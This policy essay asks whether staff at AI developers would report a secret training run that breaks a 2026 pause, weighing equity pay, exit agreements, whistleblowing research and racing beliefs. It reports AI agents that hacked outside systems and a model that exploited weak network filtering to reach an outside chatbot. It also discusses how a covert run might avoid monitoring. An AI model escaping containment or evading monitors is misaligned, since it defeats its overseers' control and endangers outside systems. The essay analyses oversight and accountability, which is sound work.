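# Would AI Lab Staff Report a Broken Training Pause? Equity, Loyalty and Belief in the Race

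## What staff could know about a broken training pause

A training pause is a stated commitment by an AI developer to stop some or all training of its most capable models, for a set time or until some condition is met. Leading developers made several such commitments in 2026, after AI systems under test had gained access to computers outside the test and in some cases attacked them. A pause is hard to check from outside because the training runs on computers that the developer owns or rents and that outsiders cannot inspect. The developer's own staff are best placed to know whether it has kept its word. Staff at AI companies made a broader version of this point in a June 2024 open letter, reported in the South China Morning Post's *OpenAI, Google DeepMind employees sign open letter calling for whistle-blower protections*. They wrote that as long as governments do not oversee AI companies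 effectively, current and former employees are among the few people who can hold these companies accountable to the public.

Here, a covert run means training that a developer carries on in secret despite a pause that forbids it. An insider is anyone whose work would let them see signs of a covert run, including employees, contractors and suppliers' staff. Reporting means telling a board, a regulator, an outside verifier or a journalist that the developer has broken its pause. Whether insiders would report depends partly on their motives, but first on how many of them would know about the run and how sure they could be.

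### The pauses of 2026

On 18 August 2026, OpenAI, the company that makes ChatGPT, announced a pause after its agents (AI systems that carry out long tasks on their own) hacked Hugging Face, a software company, in July. OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026) described a two-week halt to reinforcement learning, the stage of training in which a model attempts tasks and is rewarded for success, on the latest models that the company meant to deploy. The halt was narrow, since OpenAI continued smaller training runs and evaluations, though it kept its largest planned run on hold for longer. OpenAI wrote in a later post that it had paused "certain frontier training", and in another that the measure "did not halt all research".

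Anthropic, a rival developer that makes the Claude models, took a similar step the same summer. According to its *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026), the company paused its higher-risk reinforcement learning environments for several weeks. An environment is a set of automatically scored tasks on which a model trains. By 31 August most of this training had resumed, but some environments remained paused pending a manual review or a better version of the software that monitors for escape attempts.

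OpenAI's second pause, in September, was wider. On 20 September, an internal model exploited weak network filtering to consult an outside chatbot, which was not part of its task, according to Exame's *OpenAI reforça isolamento de IAs após acesso indevido à internet* (2026). OpenAI then stopped training its most capable models. KQED's *OpenAI Pauses Training of Latest Models After Agents Probed Government Sites* quotes the company as saying it would resume "only when we are confident that we have additional safeguards". On 23 October, OpenAI disclosed that training had resumed on 1 October, according to The Straits Times' *OpenAI resumes frontier AI training after security overhaul* (2026). Asianet Newsable's *OpenAI Resumes Advanced AI Training Following Security Strengthenings* reports that the company said the pause lasted 11 days.

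A news search on OpenAI, with results up to 31 October 2026, found no insider report that the company had broken either pause. The search did not cover Anthropic, and it would have missed a confidential report to a board or regulator. The lack of a public report is therefore only weak evidence that OpenAI kept its pauses, and it is not evidence of what staff would have done if the company had broken one.

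The dates of the September pause show how little outsiders can see. From 1 to 23 October, OpenAI was training its most capable models again without having announced it. Some people seem to have missed the news even after the announcement. *OpenAI whistleblowers and ‘a slew of cybersecurity incidents’* (Constantin, 2026) reports that twenty Democratic members of the US House of Representatives wrote on 29 October to ask the company to keep its pause in place until independent oversight existed. This doesn't make the October training a covert run, since OpenAI had promised to wait until it was confident in its safeguards and says that it was. But for those three weeks staff knew about the training and the public did not, which is the position a covert run would put them in.

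The wording of these pauses also affects how sure an insider could be that one had been broken. An engineer who noticed reinforcement learning jobs on the company's computers in early August would have had no reason for alarm, since some workloads had resumed with the company's approval. To recognise a breach, the engineer would have needed to know which model the job was training, whether the company meant to deploy it, and which exceptions managers had granted. A breach of the September condition would be even harder to prove. That condition depended on the company's own confidence, so an insider who wanted to report an early restart would have had to show that executives did not believe what they said. A fixed end date and a list of forbidden runs would give staff something to check against, but a voluntary pause doesn't have to include either.

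### Why verification proposals rely on staff

Researchers who study how to verify compliance with limits on AI have formally included staff in their proposed schemes. The most detailed treatment is *Verifying International Agreements on AI* (Baker, Kulp and colleagues, 2025), a working paper from RAND, an American policy research institute, that had not gone through formal peer review. It covers agreements between states rather than a company's promise about itself, but much of the reasoning applies to both. The paper describes six "layers" of verification, each of which could in principle detect a violation on its own. Three are technical: security features inside AI chips, devices that intercept data passing between chips, and sensors that measure things such as power use. The other three are "personnel-based": whistleblower programmes, interviews with staff, and the work of national intelligence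 agencies.

The main argument for the personnel-based layers is that they could work sooner than the technical ones. Baker and colleagues expect that violators could get round the technical layers until researchers have solved many open problems, whereas a whistleblower programme needs no new technology and has precedents in other industries. All three personnel-based layers rely on the difficulty large groups have in colluding without somebody talking. Staff can also expose attempts to defeat the technical checks, because tampering with chips or sensors requires people too.

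Who would be in a position to talk depends on the kind of cheating. Baker and colleagues distinguish three cases:

| Violation | Staff who would have information about it |
|---|---|
| False declarations about large-scale training or deployment | Researchers and engineers on the declared project; executives, officials and managers who order or coordinate the violation; specialists who defeat the technical checks |
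| Undeclared use of a known computing cluster | Researchers and engineers on the hidden project, or on a permitted project altered to conceal it; the same decision-makers and specialists; staff who oversee or manage the cluster |
| Undeclared computing capacity, such as a hidden data centre | All the kinds of staff in the row above, except that those who design and set up the cluster take the place of its managers; construction, maintenance and security workers; suppliers of chips, energy and equipment; finance, procurement and legal staff |

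The last row has by far the most witnesses, but it is the least likely to apply to a company that breaks its own pause, because such a company already has data centres and would not need to build one in secret. The electricians, chip suppliers and procurement clerks who make a secret site hard to hide would notice nothing unusual. The upper rows describe more likely forms of a covert run. A developer could run the forbidden training on its existing cluster and keep it off the internal lists, or label it as one of the smaller experiments that the pause allows. If the run were falsely labelled, the staff who manage the cluster might see heavy use without suspecting anything, and only the researchers on the run and the managers above them would then know of the breach.

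Baker and colleagues give a rough guide to how many people could report a violation by counting the names in the published contributor lists of well-known models. For OpenAI's GPT-4, they count 85 "core contributors" and 287 contributors in all, excluding staff of Microsoft, which supplied the computing infrastructure. The corresponding counts are 222 and 529 for Meta's Llama 3, and 712 and 1,254 for Google DeepMind's Gemini. They caution that the companies define these categories inconsistently, and that the lists probably omit many people who could report some violations, such as data centre workers, suppliers' staff and product teams.

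For a covert run, though, the contributor counts probably overstate the size of the team. They come from open projects, where the company had no reason to keep the team small and some reason to be generous with credit. A company hiding a run would choose its people, and a few more weeks of reinforcement learning on an existing model should take fewer of them than building a model from the start. Baker and colleagues also deal with longer efforts, which use thousands of AI chips over several months, while OpenAI's September pause lasted less than two weeks. The counts are best read as the size of the pool from which a company would draw a covert team.

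Baker and colleagues do not claim that the personnel-based layers would work reliably. They rate the effectiveness of whistleblower programmes as "unclear" because it depends on how many accomplices there are and how loyal they are. A violator might confine the work to a small group of vetted, monitored people and divide it so that few of them understood the whole. To address this, they propose letting employees see the relevant parts of their employer's declaration, since someone unaware of a violation may still know something that contradicts it. They also propose that employees visit a building controlled by the verifier, with all visits the same length so that nobody who talks stands out.

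Those safeguards work only if there is a verifier and the developer has agreed to cooperate with it. Neither OpenAI's August announcement nor Anthropic's provided for this, although Anthropic wrote that industry-wide pacing should be "legible and verifiable". The nearest equivalents at OpenAI are METR and Redwood Research, two outside organisations that study AI risk and have examined some of the company's internal systems and records. Their access is limited. In October, according to The Straits Times, OpenAI told them that it had repaired weaknesses they had found in its production safeguards, but they said they had not verified the repairs.

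OpenAI's monitoring may let more staff find out about a broken pause. Since the summer, the company has required automated monitoring of all reinforcement learning that uses tools, for models at least as capable as its Sol model. The most serious alerts go to its safety, security and research teams, so a covert run could come to the attention of people who had no part in it. To avoid this, somebody would have to exempt the run from monitoring, and colleagues could notice the exemption too. But the people on call would recognize a violation only if they knew what the pause forbids.

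Baker and colleagues point out, however, that as AI systems take over software engineering and AI research, a developer needs fewer people for a given project, so fewer people know about it. They expect some humans to remain as leaders, overseers and data centre staff. They also suggest that developers could be required to train automated engineers to refuse to help with violations and to report them. Someone would have to remove that training before a covert run, and that person would be a potential witness.

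A covert run in 2026 would still have needed researchers who understood what they were doing. At OpenAI that year, more than half of the successful agent tasks that would have taken a person four to eight hours needed at least one human intervention, according to Help Net Security's *OpenAI just hit a milestone on the road to self-improving AI*. The need for such researchers may not last many more years. As their number shrinks, the people who remain longest are the leaders, who would have ordered the run.

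### Criticism, resignation and reporting

Discussion of dissent at AI companies tends to conflate three acts that ask different things of a person. Public criticism is the mildest in one respect, since it requires an opinion but no secret information. In October 2026, three safety researchers whom OpenAI had just dismissed published a letter urging the company to keep working with outside researchers and to preserve people's ability to monitor its models. They said the company had punished them for outspokenness or for their outside contacts; OpenAI said it had dismissed them for mishandling sensitive information. KJZZ's *Fired OpenAI employees question the company's commitment to safety* (2026) covers the dispute and also mentions an Anthropic researcher who resigned with dire warnings about where the technology was heading. A person who resigns gives up their job and shows that they mean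 what they say. But the public may still learn nothing new about what the company is doing, and the person loses access to any facts that come later.

In KJZZ's account, neither the letter nor the resignation alleged that a company had broken a pause. To report a broken pause, someone has to make that allegation in enough detail for others to check it. That will usually mean revealing confidential information, and if only thirty people knew about the training run, the company can narrow its search for the source to those thirty.

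One episode at OpenAI comes closer. Months before the Hugging Face attack, two employees emailed top executives to say that the company was not properly monitoring its newest models during testing. The executives answered that the tests had to move quickly so that the models could come out on time, according to DT Next's *OpenAI Ignored Employees Who Warned It Wasn’t Doing Enough About Security*, which carries the text of a New York Times investigation. The warning was specific, and the workers did eventually speak to journalists. But it did not concern a pause, and it went first to the executives responsible, who would already know about a covert run.

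### Equity, vesting and tender offers

Staff at AI companies receive part of their pay as equity, meaning shares in the company or rights to shares or profits. This equity vests, or becomes theirs, on a schedule, and someone who leaves early normally loses whatever has not yet vested. If a grant vests evenly over four years, a person who resigns or is dismissed after one year keeps a quarter of it. Even vested shares can be hard to sell while a company is private, because no stock exchange trades them. Staff then often depend on a tender offer, an arranged sale in which they may sell some of their shares to investors. Equity can therefore discourage staff from reporting a broken pause. Dismissal would cost them their unvested equity, a scandal could lower the value of the rest, and they may be able to sell only when the company arranges it. Some departing staff also sign an exit agreement,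 a contract that may forbid them to criticise the company.

People disagree about what insiders would do if they knew of a covert training run. Some think insiders would stay silent because they hold equity, and a report would endanger their own wealth and their colleagues'. Others think many would see no need to report it, because they believe in the company's mission and expect rivals to keep training regardless. Still others think a covert run would involve so many people that at least one would report it, even if the rest had reasons not to.

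## The view that equity would keep staff silent

People who expect staff to stay silent can point to three financial pressures. An insider who reports may lose unvested equity, and the report may lower the value of the rest. A training pause may also hold the share price down, in which case a covert run protects everyone's holdings and a report removes that protection. All three pressures grow with the size of the holdings, which are very large at OpenAI and Anthropic.

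### What staff hold and when they can sell it

OpenAI's stock pay averaged $1.5 million for each of its roughly 4,000 employees in 2025, according to Wall Street Journal figures cited by Fortune (2026). *OpenAI's stock compensation averages $1.5 million per employee*, published by The Decoder, reports from the same data that this is about 34 times what large technology companies typically paid before they went public. Stock pay equaled 46.2% of OpenAI's revenue, compared with an average of about 6% at 18 technology companies. If a few star researchers receive much larger grants, the average overstates what most staff get.

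Technology companies usually impose a "cliff", an initial period, typically 12 months, in which no equity vests. OpenAI cut its cliff to six months in April 2025 and told staff in December that it was ending it, according to Bloomberg Law's *OpenAI to End Equity Vesting Period for Employees, WSJ Says* (2025). The aim was to make new staff more willing to take risks, since they would no longer have to worry about losing their job before any of their equity had vested, according to the Wall Street Journal, as cited in *Amid talent war, OpenAI ends new hire vesting restriction* (Nusca, 2025). OpenAI was presumably thinking of product ideas rather than whistleblowing, but it shared a premise with people who expect staff to stay silent, which is that employees are more cautious when they have unvested equity at stake. The change helps only in the first months of a job.

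OpenAI helps decide who may take part in its tender offers. In the December 2024 sale, current employees had priority over former ones if sellers offered more shares than the investor wanted (Fortune, 2024). The October 2025 sale was four times as large. More than 600 current and former employees sold shares, for an average of about $11 million each, and roughly 75 of them sold the maximum of $30 million, according to The Decoder. Wallstreetcn's *Pre-IPO Cash-Out* (2026) reports another sale in August 2026 and says that OpenAI had filed confidentially in June to list its shares but had not set a date.

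Anthropic held a comparable sale in spring 2026. Bloomberg Law's *Anthropic Plans Employee Tender Offer at $350 Billion Valuation* (2026) reported the plan in February, and Outlook Business' *Anthropic Opens $5–6Bn Employee Share Sale at $350Bn Valuation* gave the conditions. IBTimes UK's *Anthropic's Potential $1.5T IPO Could Turn Early Employees Into Centi-Millionaires* gave the final amount, drawing on the company's filing with the US Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC).

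| Tender offer | Amount | Main terms |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI, December 2024 | Up to $1.6 billion | Vested shares from grants more than two years old; limit of $10 million a person |
| OpenAI, October 2025 | $6.6 billion | Sellers must have held their shares for two years; limit of $30 million a person |
| Anthropic, April 2026 | $4.66 billion | Current and former staff with at least a year's service; $25.91 a share |
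| OpenAI, August 2026 | About $7 billion | Current and former staff; price based on a company value of $852 billion |

Many Anthropic employees chose not to sell their shares in April. SightsIn Plus' *Why Anthropic Employees Are Refusing to Sell Their Shares* (2026) reports that fewer sold than investors had hoped, and attributes this to optimism about the company. Anthropic listed on the Nasdaq on 19 November 2026 at $83 a share, more than three times the April price, and raised $81.3 billion, which CBS News' *Anthropic shares jump in Nasdaq trading debut after record IPO* (2026) calls a record. Stan's *Anthropic shares close 17% above IPO price* (2026) reports that the shares ended the first day at just over $97. Anyone who kept all their shares in April now has far more to lose if the price falls.

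Much of the staff's wealth at Anthropic is in options, which are rights to buy shares at a fixed price. As of 30 June 2026, the shares covered by these options were worth an estimated $98.2 billion more than holders would pay for them, according to IBTimes UK. Options that had already vested accounted for $50.1 billion of that. Anthropic also had yet to record $23.7 billion in expenses for restricted stock units, which are promises to give employees shares once they meet certain conditions. The filing does not show how these sums are divided among individuals. Early staff probably hold a large part, since the company grew from about 940 employees at the end of 2024 to 5,300 by September 2026.

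Anthropic employees other than the founders could sell up to 10% of their holdings from the first day of trading, and most holders must wait up to 180 days to sell freely, according to The Tech Portal's *Anthropic opens at $111.50, breaching $2Tn valuation, but has pared gains since* (2026). The prospectus sets a series of dates in between, several tied to the company's financial results, and Financial Express' *Anthropic Stock Lock-Up Expiry* lists them all. On the first day, up to 316 million shares held by directors, officers, consultants and current and former staff became eligible for sale, worth about $26 billion at the listing price. If those shares are the 10%, the group held roughly $260 billion in total.

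Once these restrictions end, Anthropic's staff will be able to sell vested shares on the open market, and the company will no longer decide when they can sell or whether former staff can sell too. That weakens one source of control over employees, but it helps less if an insider already knows of a covert training run. US law forbids trading on important nonpublic information, and a secret breach of a public promise might well qualify. In that case, the insider would have to keep the shares until the news came out or sell them illegally.

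The people who would order a covert run, or hear a report of one, have very different financial stakes. Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, has no equity in the company, according to Fortune, while its president, Greg Brockman, said in court that his shares were worth roughly $30 billion. Anthropic's seven co-founders have each pledged 80% of their equity to philanthropy, though they can revoke the pledges. Anthropic's *Form S-1* (2026), filed before its listing, also describes a Long-Term Benefit Trust whose "financially disinterested" trustees elect a majority of the board. An insider at Anthropic could therefore report to directors whose electors would lose nothing if the share price fell. However, the blogger Mowshowitz (2026) writes in *Anthropic Files Its S-1* that the founders can overrule the trust if the employees side with them.

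### What a report would cost one insider

The following example is an illustration with invented numbers. An insider holds $2 million of vested shares and $3 million of unvested shares. If this person reports a covert run, the share price falls by 20%. There is also a 50% chance that the company dismisses them, in which case they lose all their unvested shares. The expected loss has three parts:

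- The vested shares lose a fifth of their value whether or not the company dismisses the insider, which costs $0.4 million.
- There is a 50% chance of losing the $3 million of unvested shares, which costs $1.5 million on average.
- There is a 50% chance of keeping the job, and then the unvested shares lose a fifth of their value, or $0.6 million. On average that costs $0.3 million.

The expected loss is $2.2 million, or 44% of the insider's holding in the company. If *V* is the value of the vested shares, *U* the value of the unvested shares, *d* the fractional fall in price and *p* the chance of dismissal, the expected loss is *dV* + *pU* + (1 − *p*)*dU*. This equals *d*(*V* + *U*) + *p*(1 − *d*)*U*, where the first term is the loss from the falling price ($1.0 million here) and the second is the extra loss from possible dismissal ($1.2 million).

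| Case | Loss on vested shares | Unvested shares lost through dismissal | Loss on unvested shares if the insider stays | Expected loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original example | $0.4m | $1.5m | $0.3m | $2.2m |
| $2m more has vested ($4m vested, $1m unvested) | $0.8m | $0.5m | $0.1m | $1.4m |
| Chance of dismissal is 10% | $0.4m | $0.3m | $0.54m | $1.24m |
| Everything has vested ($5m) | $1.0m | $0 | $0 | $1.0m |
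| Share price does not fall | $0 | $1.5m | $0 | $1.5m |

Vesting lowers the cost of reporting because dismissal cannot take away what the employee already owns. For the same person with the same $5 million, reporting would cost $0.8 million less after another $2 million had vested. Cutting the chance of dismissal from 50% to 10% would lower the cost by nearly $1 million, so a channel that kept the reporter's name secret would be worth a great deal to someone with a large unvested grant. However, it is hard to keep a reporter's name secret when the team is small and covert.

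The example's split between vested and unvested shares is roughly realistic. If one adds Anthropic's restricted stock units, at their accounting cost, to its unvested options, about 41% of the total had vested by June 2026, compared with 40% in the example. The comparison is loose because it uses accounting cost rather than market value and leaves out shares that staff already owned outright.

The calculation assumes that the price would hold up if the insider stayed silent. If a colleague would report the run anyway, the price falls in either case, and reporting costs the insider only the $1.2 million from the risk of dismissal. An insider who wants the truth to come out but also wants to protect their savings would do best if someone else reported it. Everyone on the team can reason this way, so each of them has a motive to wait.

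A dismissed engineer might also find another job with a new grant of shares. OpenAI shortened its cliff while competing for staff, and Bloomberg Law reports that Elon Musk's xAI made a similar change. If a new employer made up half of the lost shares, the expected loss in the original example would fall from $2.2 million to $1.45 million. But a rival that runs its own secret projects might hesitate to hire someone known for exposing one.

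The same loss also hurts some people much more than others. Losing $2.2 million would take nearly half the wealth of an employee who has only the $5 million in shares from the example, but about 6% of the wealth of a colleague who also has $30 million in the bank from an earlier tender offer. A large equity stake can therefore make reporting easier once an employee has turned it into cash, and OpenAI's tender offers have given hundreds of current and former staff that kind of financial independence. The argument that equity keeps staff silent is much stronger for unsold shares, which are usually what people who make it have in mind.

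Colleagues would also lose money. In June 2026, a 20% fall in Anthropic's share price would have cut the value of its outstanding options by more than $19 billion. An insider considering a report knows that it could cost friends the price of a house, and that they may find out who made it.

### How a pause affects the value of pay

The pressures in the example begin with a report, but the pause itself would create another. In *Employee Incentives Make AGI Lab Pauses More Costly*, Jurkovic writes that if a company suddenly stopped training its best models, the people who train them would lose their main work and perhaps their positions. Jurkovic would not be surprised by a revolt as large as the one that followed the OpenAI board's dismissal of Altman in November 2023. The staff with the most to lose tend to have high status and long service, so they could rally others. They could also move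 to a competitor that had not paused.

Jurkovic also mentions that employees might break the pause themselves. Researchers who resent it could start a covert run without orders from executives, and colleagues who noticed would have to report their own team. Discussions of covert runs tend to assume instead that executives give the order and staff decide whether to expose it. To reduce the resentment, Jurkovic suggests early warning of a pause, other projects to move to, or up to several years of paid leave. The post is based on reasoning rather than research, and Jurkovic claims no real knowledge of how AI companies govern themselves.

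The link to equity comes from a reader's comment under the post, which urges companies to pay staff mainly in money that keeps its value when work on more capable models stops, because a stop would greatly reduce the value of rights to future profits. Another reader agrees and suggests that the companies buy back shares their staff already hold. Outside investors have since bought staff shares through tender offers, but only vested shares and only up to a limit.

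How much a pause would lower the share price depends on how long it lasts. Investors who value a company on its profits over many years have little reason to care about a pause as short as OpenAI's in September. They would have more reason to care about an open-ended pause, especially at a company with large bills. According to The Tech Portal, Anthropic has committed to about $895 billion of purchases and leases, nearly all for computing power and infrastructure, with $69.8 billion due within 12 months. Mowshowitz reads the company's filing as a plan to have AI systems improve their successors, with a warning that Anthropic will lose to its rivals if it fails. On that reading, a long pause by Anthropic alone would damage the plan that shareholders have invested in.

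Anthropic has at least told those shareholders to expect some delay. On the day of the listing, its chief executive, Dario Amodei, promised to take as long as necessary to train and release its systems and wrote, "We will not bend to either business or political pressure," according to Hindustan Times' *Anthropic CEO vows not to compromise on AI safety after record IPO*. Investors who believed him should already have allowed for pauses in the price they paid, so a pause would lower the share price less. It would shock investors who took the promise as publicity, as well as employees who had counted on the share price.

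A pause also affects insiders differently from outside investors. When a company announces a pause, investors value its shares less if they think the pause will hurt it. They do not know about a covert training run, so the run cannot raise the share price while it stays secret. Insiders who know about the run can expect a gain later, when the company releases a better model than outsiders thought it could have. A report would take away that gain even if the share price did not move that day. The example leaves out this loss, which could be the largest item for staff who expect the next model to multiply the company's value.

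### OpenAI's exit agreements

For years, employees who left OpenAI could lose their vested equity, a risk the example omits because it considers only a fall in share price. On 17 May 2024, shortly after two senior safety researchers left the company, the journalist Kelsey Piper described its exit agreement in Vox. The agreement forbade former employees to criticise OpenAI for the rest of their lives or to reveal that they had promised not to. Those who refused to sign, or who signed and broke the terms, could lose all their vested equity, which for many was worth millions of dollars.

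Altman replied publicly the next day. He wrote that OpenAI had never taken back anyone's vested equity and would not do so, that he had not known the threat was in the paperwork, and that it embarrassed him. Piper then published a second article, based on leaked documents that gave the company broad powers to cancel former employees' equity and to keep them out of tender offers. Some of the documents bore Altman's signature. A former employee shut out of every tender offer still owns the shares but has no practical way to sell them.

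Within a week of the first article, OpenAI wrote to former staff that it would not cancel their vested equity, whether or not they had signed. It also released them from their promise not to criticise the company, unless the company had made the same promise to them. At least one person, the researcher Daniel Kokotajlo, had already refused to sign, expecting to lose his equity.

In July 2024, the dispute moved from criticism of OpenAI to reports to regulators, when the Washington Post reported on a whistleblower complaint to the SEC. The whistleblowers alleged that OpenAI's contracts required staff to get the company's consent before disclosing information to federal authorities, and to waive their right to any payment for doing so. SEC rules forbid companies from impeding people from reporting possible securities law violations. OpenAI said that its whistleblower policy protected the right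 to make such disclosures and that it had already removed the ban on criticism from its exit paperwork.

This episode is the best direct evidence that an AI developer has used equity to keep people quiet. If dismissal under the old terms put all $5 million at risk, the expected loss from a report for the insider in the example would rise from $2.2 million to $3.0 million. The increase is larger for someone who has already left with $2 million of vested shares and has no job to lose. A 20% fall in price would cost that person $0.4 million, while cancellation would cost the whole $2 million.

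In other industries, much of the inside information about suspected wrongdoing seems to come from former staff. *When Employees Speak Up*, a study of US lawsuits in which shareholders accuse a company of fraud, reports that lawyers often rely on confidential witnesses, most of whom are former employees. People who have left no longer fear dismissal and have no unvested equity to protect, so an agreement that threatens their vested equity could deter those who are otherwise freest to speak.

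But the threat worked only while few people knew about it. OpenAI gave up the terms within days of the press reporting them, partly because its current employees also learned of them. A company that tried the same thing today would have to expect a similar leak. It could still favour loyal staff less openly, such as through the preference for current employees in the tender offer seven months later.

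### What studies of accounting fraud found

Researchers have not been able to study how equity affects the reporting of covert AI training, because there is no known case. The closest research is on false accounts, and its best-known result comes from Call, Kedia and Rajgopal (2016), in *Rank and file employees and the discovery of misreporting*. They used shareholder lawsuits filed between 1996 and 2011 to find firms that had broken financial reporting rules, then measured how many stock options these firms gave to rank-and-file employees (those below the executives).

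Call and colleagues found that the firms granted more options while they were misreporting, compared with both control firms and their own grants in years without violations. The second comparison weakens the objection that dishonest firms might be generous with options every year. Among the firms that misreported, those that granted more options during the violation were also more likely to avoid allegations from whistleblowers. Call and colleagues conclude that firms discourage whistleblowing by giving employees a reason to stay quiet.

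Sloan's reply in the same journal issue, *Discussion of: Rank and file employees and the discovery of misreporting* (2016), calls the evidence intriguing but "largely circumstantial and puzzling in several respects". He wants further research to rule out other explanations and find out what motivated the employees.

Firms might grant more options during a fraud without intending to buy silence. A firm that inflates its profits also inflates its share price, and a rising price makes options an attractive way to pay people. A firm that misreports because it is short of money may grant options to save cash. The link with fewer allegations is harder to explain in these ways, but a lack of allegations can also mean that few employees knew. The study is also biased towards understating the effect, because it includes only firms whose violations came to light and so would miss any firm that bought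 complete silence.

Experiments can avoid some of these problems, because the researcher decides what equity each person holds. Scheetz, Wall and Wilson, in *How stock options influence whistleblowing intentions*, recruited 211 people who had received stock options at work, most of them managers or executives. Each read a story about a department manager, paid mostly in options, who discovers that a superior is overstating the company's profits. They then rated, from 1 to 7, how likely they would be to report the superior through an anonymous website.

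Scheetz and colleagues varied two facts in the story. A quarter of the manager's options vested either the next day or in four years. The market price was $30 a share, and the manager could use the options to buy shares at either $20, which made the options valuable, or $40, which made them worthless for the time being.

Willingness to report was highest, at 6.04, among people with valuable options that were about to vest, the opposite of what we would expect if equity simply kept people silent. It was 5.80 among people whose options were worthless and years from vesting, and roughly 5.4 to 5.5 in the two remaining groups, judging from the averages the paper gives. Scheetz and colleagues explain the top score by saying that people with something to lose want to stop the fraud before it damages the company further. Participants who scored higher on a test of self-interest were also more willing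 to report.

Scheetz and colleagues also compared option holders with a separate group of 216 salaried employees, whose story did not involve options. The average was 5.69 for the option holders and 5.85 for the others, a difference small enough to be due to chance. They take this as support for Sloan. But 57% of the second group had held stock options at some point, which weakens the comparison.

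The experiment has other limits. The paper is a draft marked as under substantial revision. Nearly everyone said they would report, which is easy to say in a survey when no real money or job is at stake. The anonymous website also removes most of the fear of dismissal, and dismissal accounts for more than half of the loss in the $2.2 million example. The experiment is therefore weak evidence of how much pressure unvested equity puts on someone the company could identify.

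Among participants whose options were about to vest, 65% said they would sell their shares on discovering the fraud, and 85% recognised when asked that this was insider trading. Their willingness to sell was unrelated to their willingness to report. In an earlier experiment by Rose, Brink and Norman (2018), which Scheetz and colleagues cite, managers with shares they could sell freely were less willing to report than managers with restricted shares. Managers who can sell can avoid the loss without stopping the fraud, while those with restricted shares remain exposed to it. If the same holds at AI companies, the end of Anthropic's selling restrictions could make some staff less likely to report, even though it frees them from the company's control.

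A later study, *Rank-and-File Accounting Employee Incentives and Financial Reporting Quality* (Armstrong, Kepler and colleagues, 2022), found that the links between accounting employees' incentives and the quality of their firms' reports were stronger at firms whose contracts gave senior executives more reason to misreport. This suggests that superiors have an influence, so the same amount of employee equity might matter more at a developer whose leaders badly want the covert run.

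### Whether the share price would fall

Exposing a covert training run affects shareholders differently from exposing accounting fraud. When fraud comes to light, investors learn that the company earned less than it claimed, so the shares were never worth what they paid. News of a covert run would also show that the company has been dishonest, but some investors might buy shares because the company may have a better model than they thought.

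The share price could still fall because of what the company would have to pay. Makridis and Zhou, in *Firm Reputation Following Financial Misconduct*, describe how penalties and lawsuit costs cause an immediate drop in the share price after financial misconduct becomes public. They also cite evidence that firms cut staff after detection, which would put colleagues' jobs at risk as well as their shares. For a covert training run, much would depend on whether breaking the promise carried a legal penalty. Breaking a voluntary pause carries no fine in itself. A listed company that told investors it had stopped training when it had not could face action for misleading them, but only if the pause was important enough to affect the share price. Customers might also leave, or a government might order the company to stop training.

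In the example, the expected loss from a report rises from $2.2 million to $2.9 million if penalties and lost business cut the share price by 40%, and falls to $1.5 million if the price does not move. If investors welcome the secret model and the price rises by 10%, the insider still expects to lose $1.15 million, because dismissal would take away shares that are now worth more. Fear of dismissal is therefore a more reliable reason for staff to stay silent than fear of a falling price, which depends on penalties that nobody has yet tested.

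The protective motive in the experiment by Scheetz and colleagues may not apply to AI lab staff either. Participants could think that reporting the fraud would protect the company it was harming. Staff who know of a covert training run may believe that their company needs it to survive. Those who own shares and want the company to prosper would then have a reason to stay silent, unless they also think that exposure is inevitable and that an early confession would do less damage.

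The sums at stake are far larger than those in the older research. The firms that Call and colleagues studied gave options to ordinary employees whose wealth rarely depended on them, while stock pay at OpenAI averages $1.5 million a year. If modest grants discouraged even a few people from reporting, grants of this size could discourage many more. The research does not show whether the effect keeps growing with the amount or fades once people feel rich.

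The financial pressure to stay silent would also vary within a company. At least four in five of Anthropic's employees joined after the end of 2024, so if their grants vest over four years, as is common, most of them still have more unvested equity than vested. They have the most to fear from dismissal. But a company that wanted to hide a training run would probably staff it with people it had known for years, and many of those would already own most of their shares and have sold some of them. Money alone would do the least to keep them silent, and the company would rely more on their loyalty.

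## The view that staff would think a secret training run justified

A researcher who has already sold most of their shares might still keep quiet about a covert training run because they think it is right. The company then doesn't need to buy their silence, since it can rely on two attitudes that many of its staff already hold. One is mission identification, which means seeing the organisation's purpose and success as part of who you are. The other is the racing belief, which holds that rivals will keep training, so stopping gives them the lead.

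An insider who holds both could reason as follows:

1. The world is safer if a careful developer leads in AI, and this company is careful.
2. Rivals will not stop training, or will claim to have stopped and then cheat.
3. If this company stops, those rivals will take the lead.
4. A covert run therefore serves the mission, and reporting it would harm the mission.

Someone who reasons this way may be neither greedy nor afraid, and may even see their silence as a sacrifice. But every step is open to doubt, and the argument includes no reason why the run would have to be secret.

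### Whether the company would still be the careful one

Anthropic claims in its *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026), a voluntary framework for managing catastrophic risks, that careful developers need to stay at the front. If responsible developers stopped while others went on, it wrote, they would "lose their ability to do safety research and advance the public benefit". Many staff joined Anthropic because they accept some version of this claim.

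But if a company's lead is valuable because the company is careful, a covert run would make that lead less valuable. OpenAI and Anthropic paused training in 2026 because they were not satisfied with their own safeguards. A company that continued in secret would be lying to the public and training without the safeguards it had said it needed.

An insider who defends the run must therefore believe that the company is being careful in some other way. They might think the engineers have already fixed the fault and the pause continues only for appearances, which someone who built the fix could easily believe. OpenAI's September condition, which rested on the company's own confidence, left plenty of room for honest disagreement about this.

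Staff may also believe in the mission without thinking that their own company has to lead. In its 2018 charter, OpenAI promised to stop competing with any safety-conscious project that came close to building human-level AI first, and to help it instead. An OpenAI engineer who would be content with Anthropic in the lead has little reason to cover up a run at OpenAI. The argument for a secret run is most persuasive to staff who think every serious rival is worse than their own employer.

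### Whether rivals would keep training

Senior people in the industry have said openly that stopping alone makes little sense. Jared Kaplan, Anthropic's chief science officer, told TIME that the company did not see the sense in unilateral commitments "if competitors are blazing ahead", as PC Gamer reports. According to Semafor, the chief executives of Anthropic and Google DeepMind had recently voiced similar concerns, suggesting that no AI company could slow down by itself without regulators. None of them was defending a secret breach of a promise, but staff can pick up the racing belief from hearing their leaders say such things.

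Jacob Coxon, a researcher who had just resigned from Anthropic, described to Axios in September 2026 how the belief can grow too strong. He said there sometimes seemed to be "excessive paranoia of OpenAI, excessive paranoia of China", which can help justify pushing ahead. In the same interview, *Scoop* (Mills, 2026), he said that people under pressure to race have to cut corners or "skip steps in the oversight process". He added that he had not seen Anthropic compromise safety to outlast its competitors, and that his concern was about the future.

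Coxon had worked at OpenAI before joining Anthropic, so he could compare what Anthropic staff feared about OpenAI with what he had seen there. He had no inside view of Chinese developers, and he had spent only four months at Anthropic. His remark is one person's impression, but it concerns the attitude the justification depends on.

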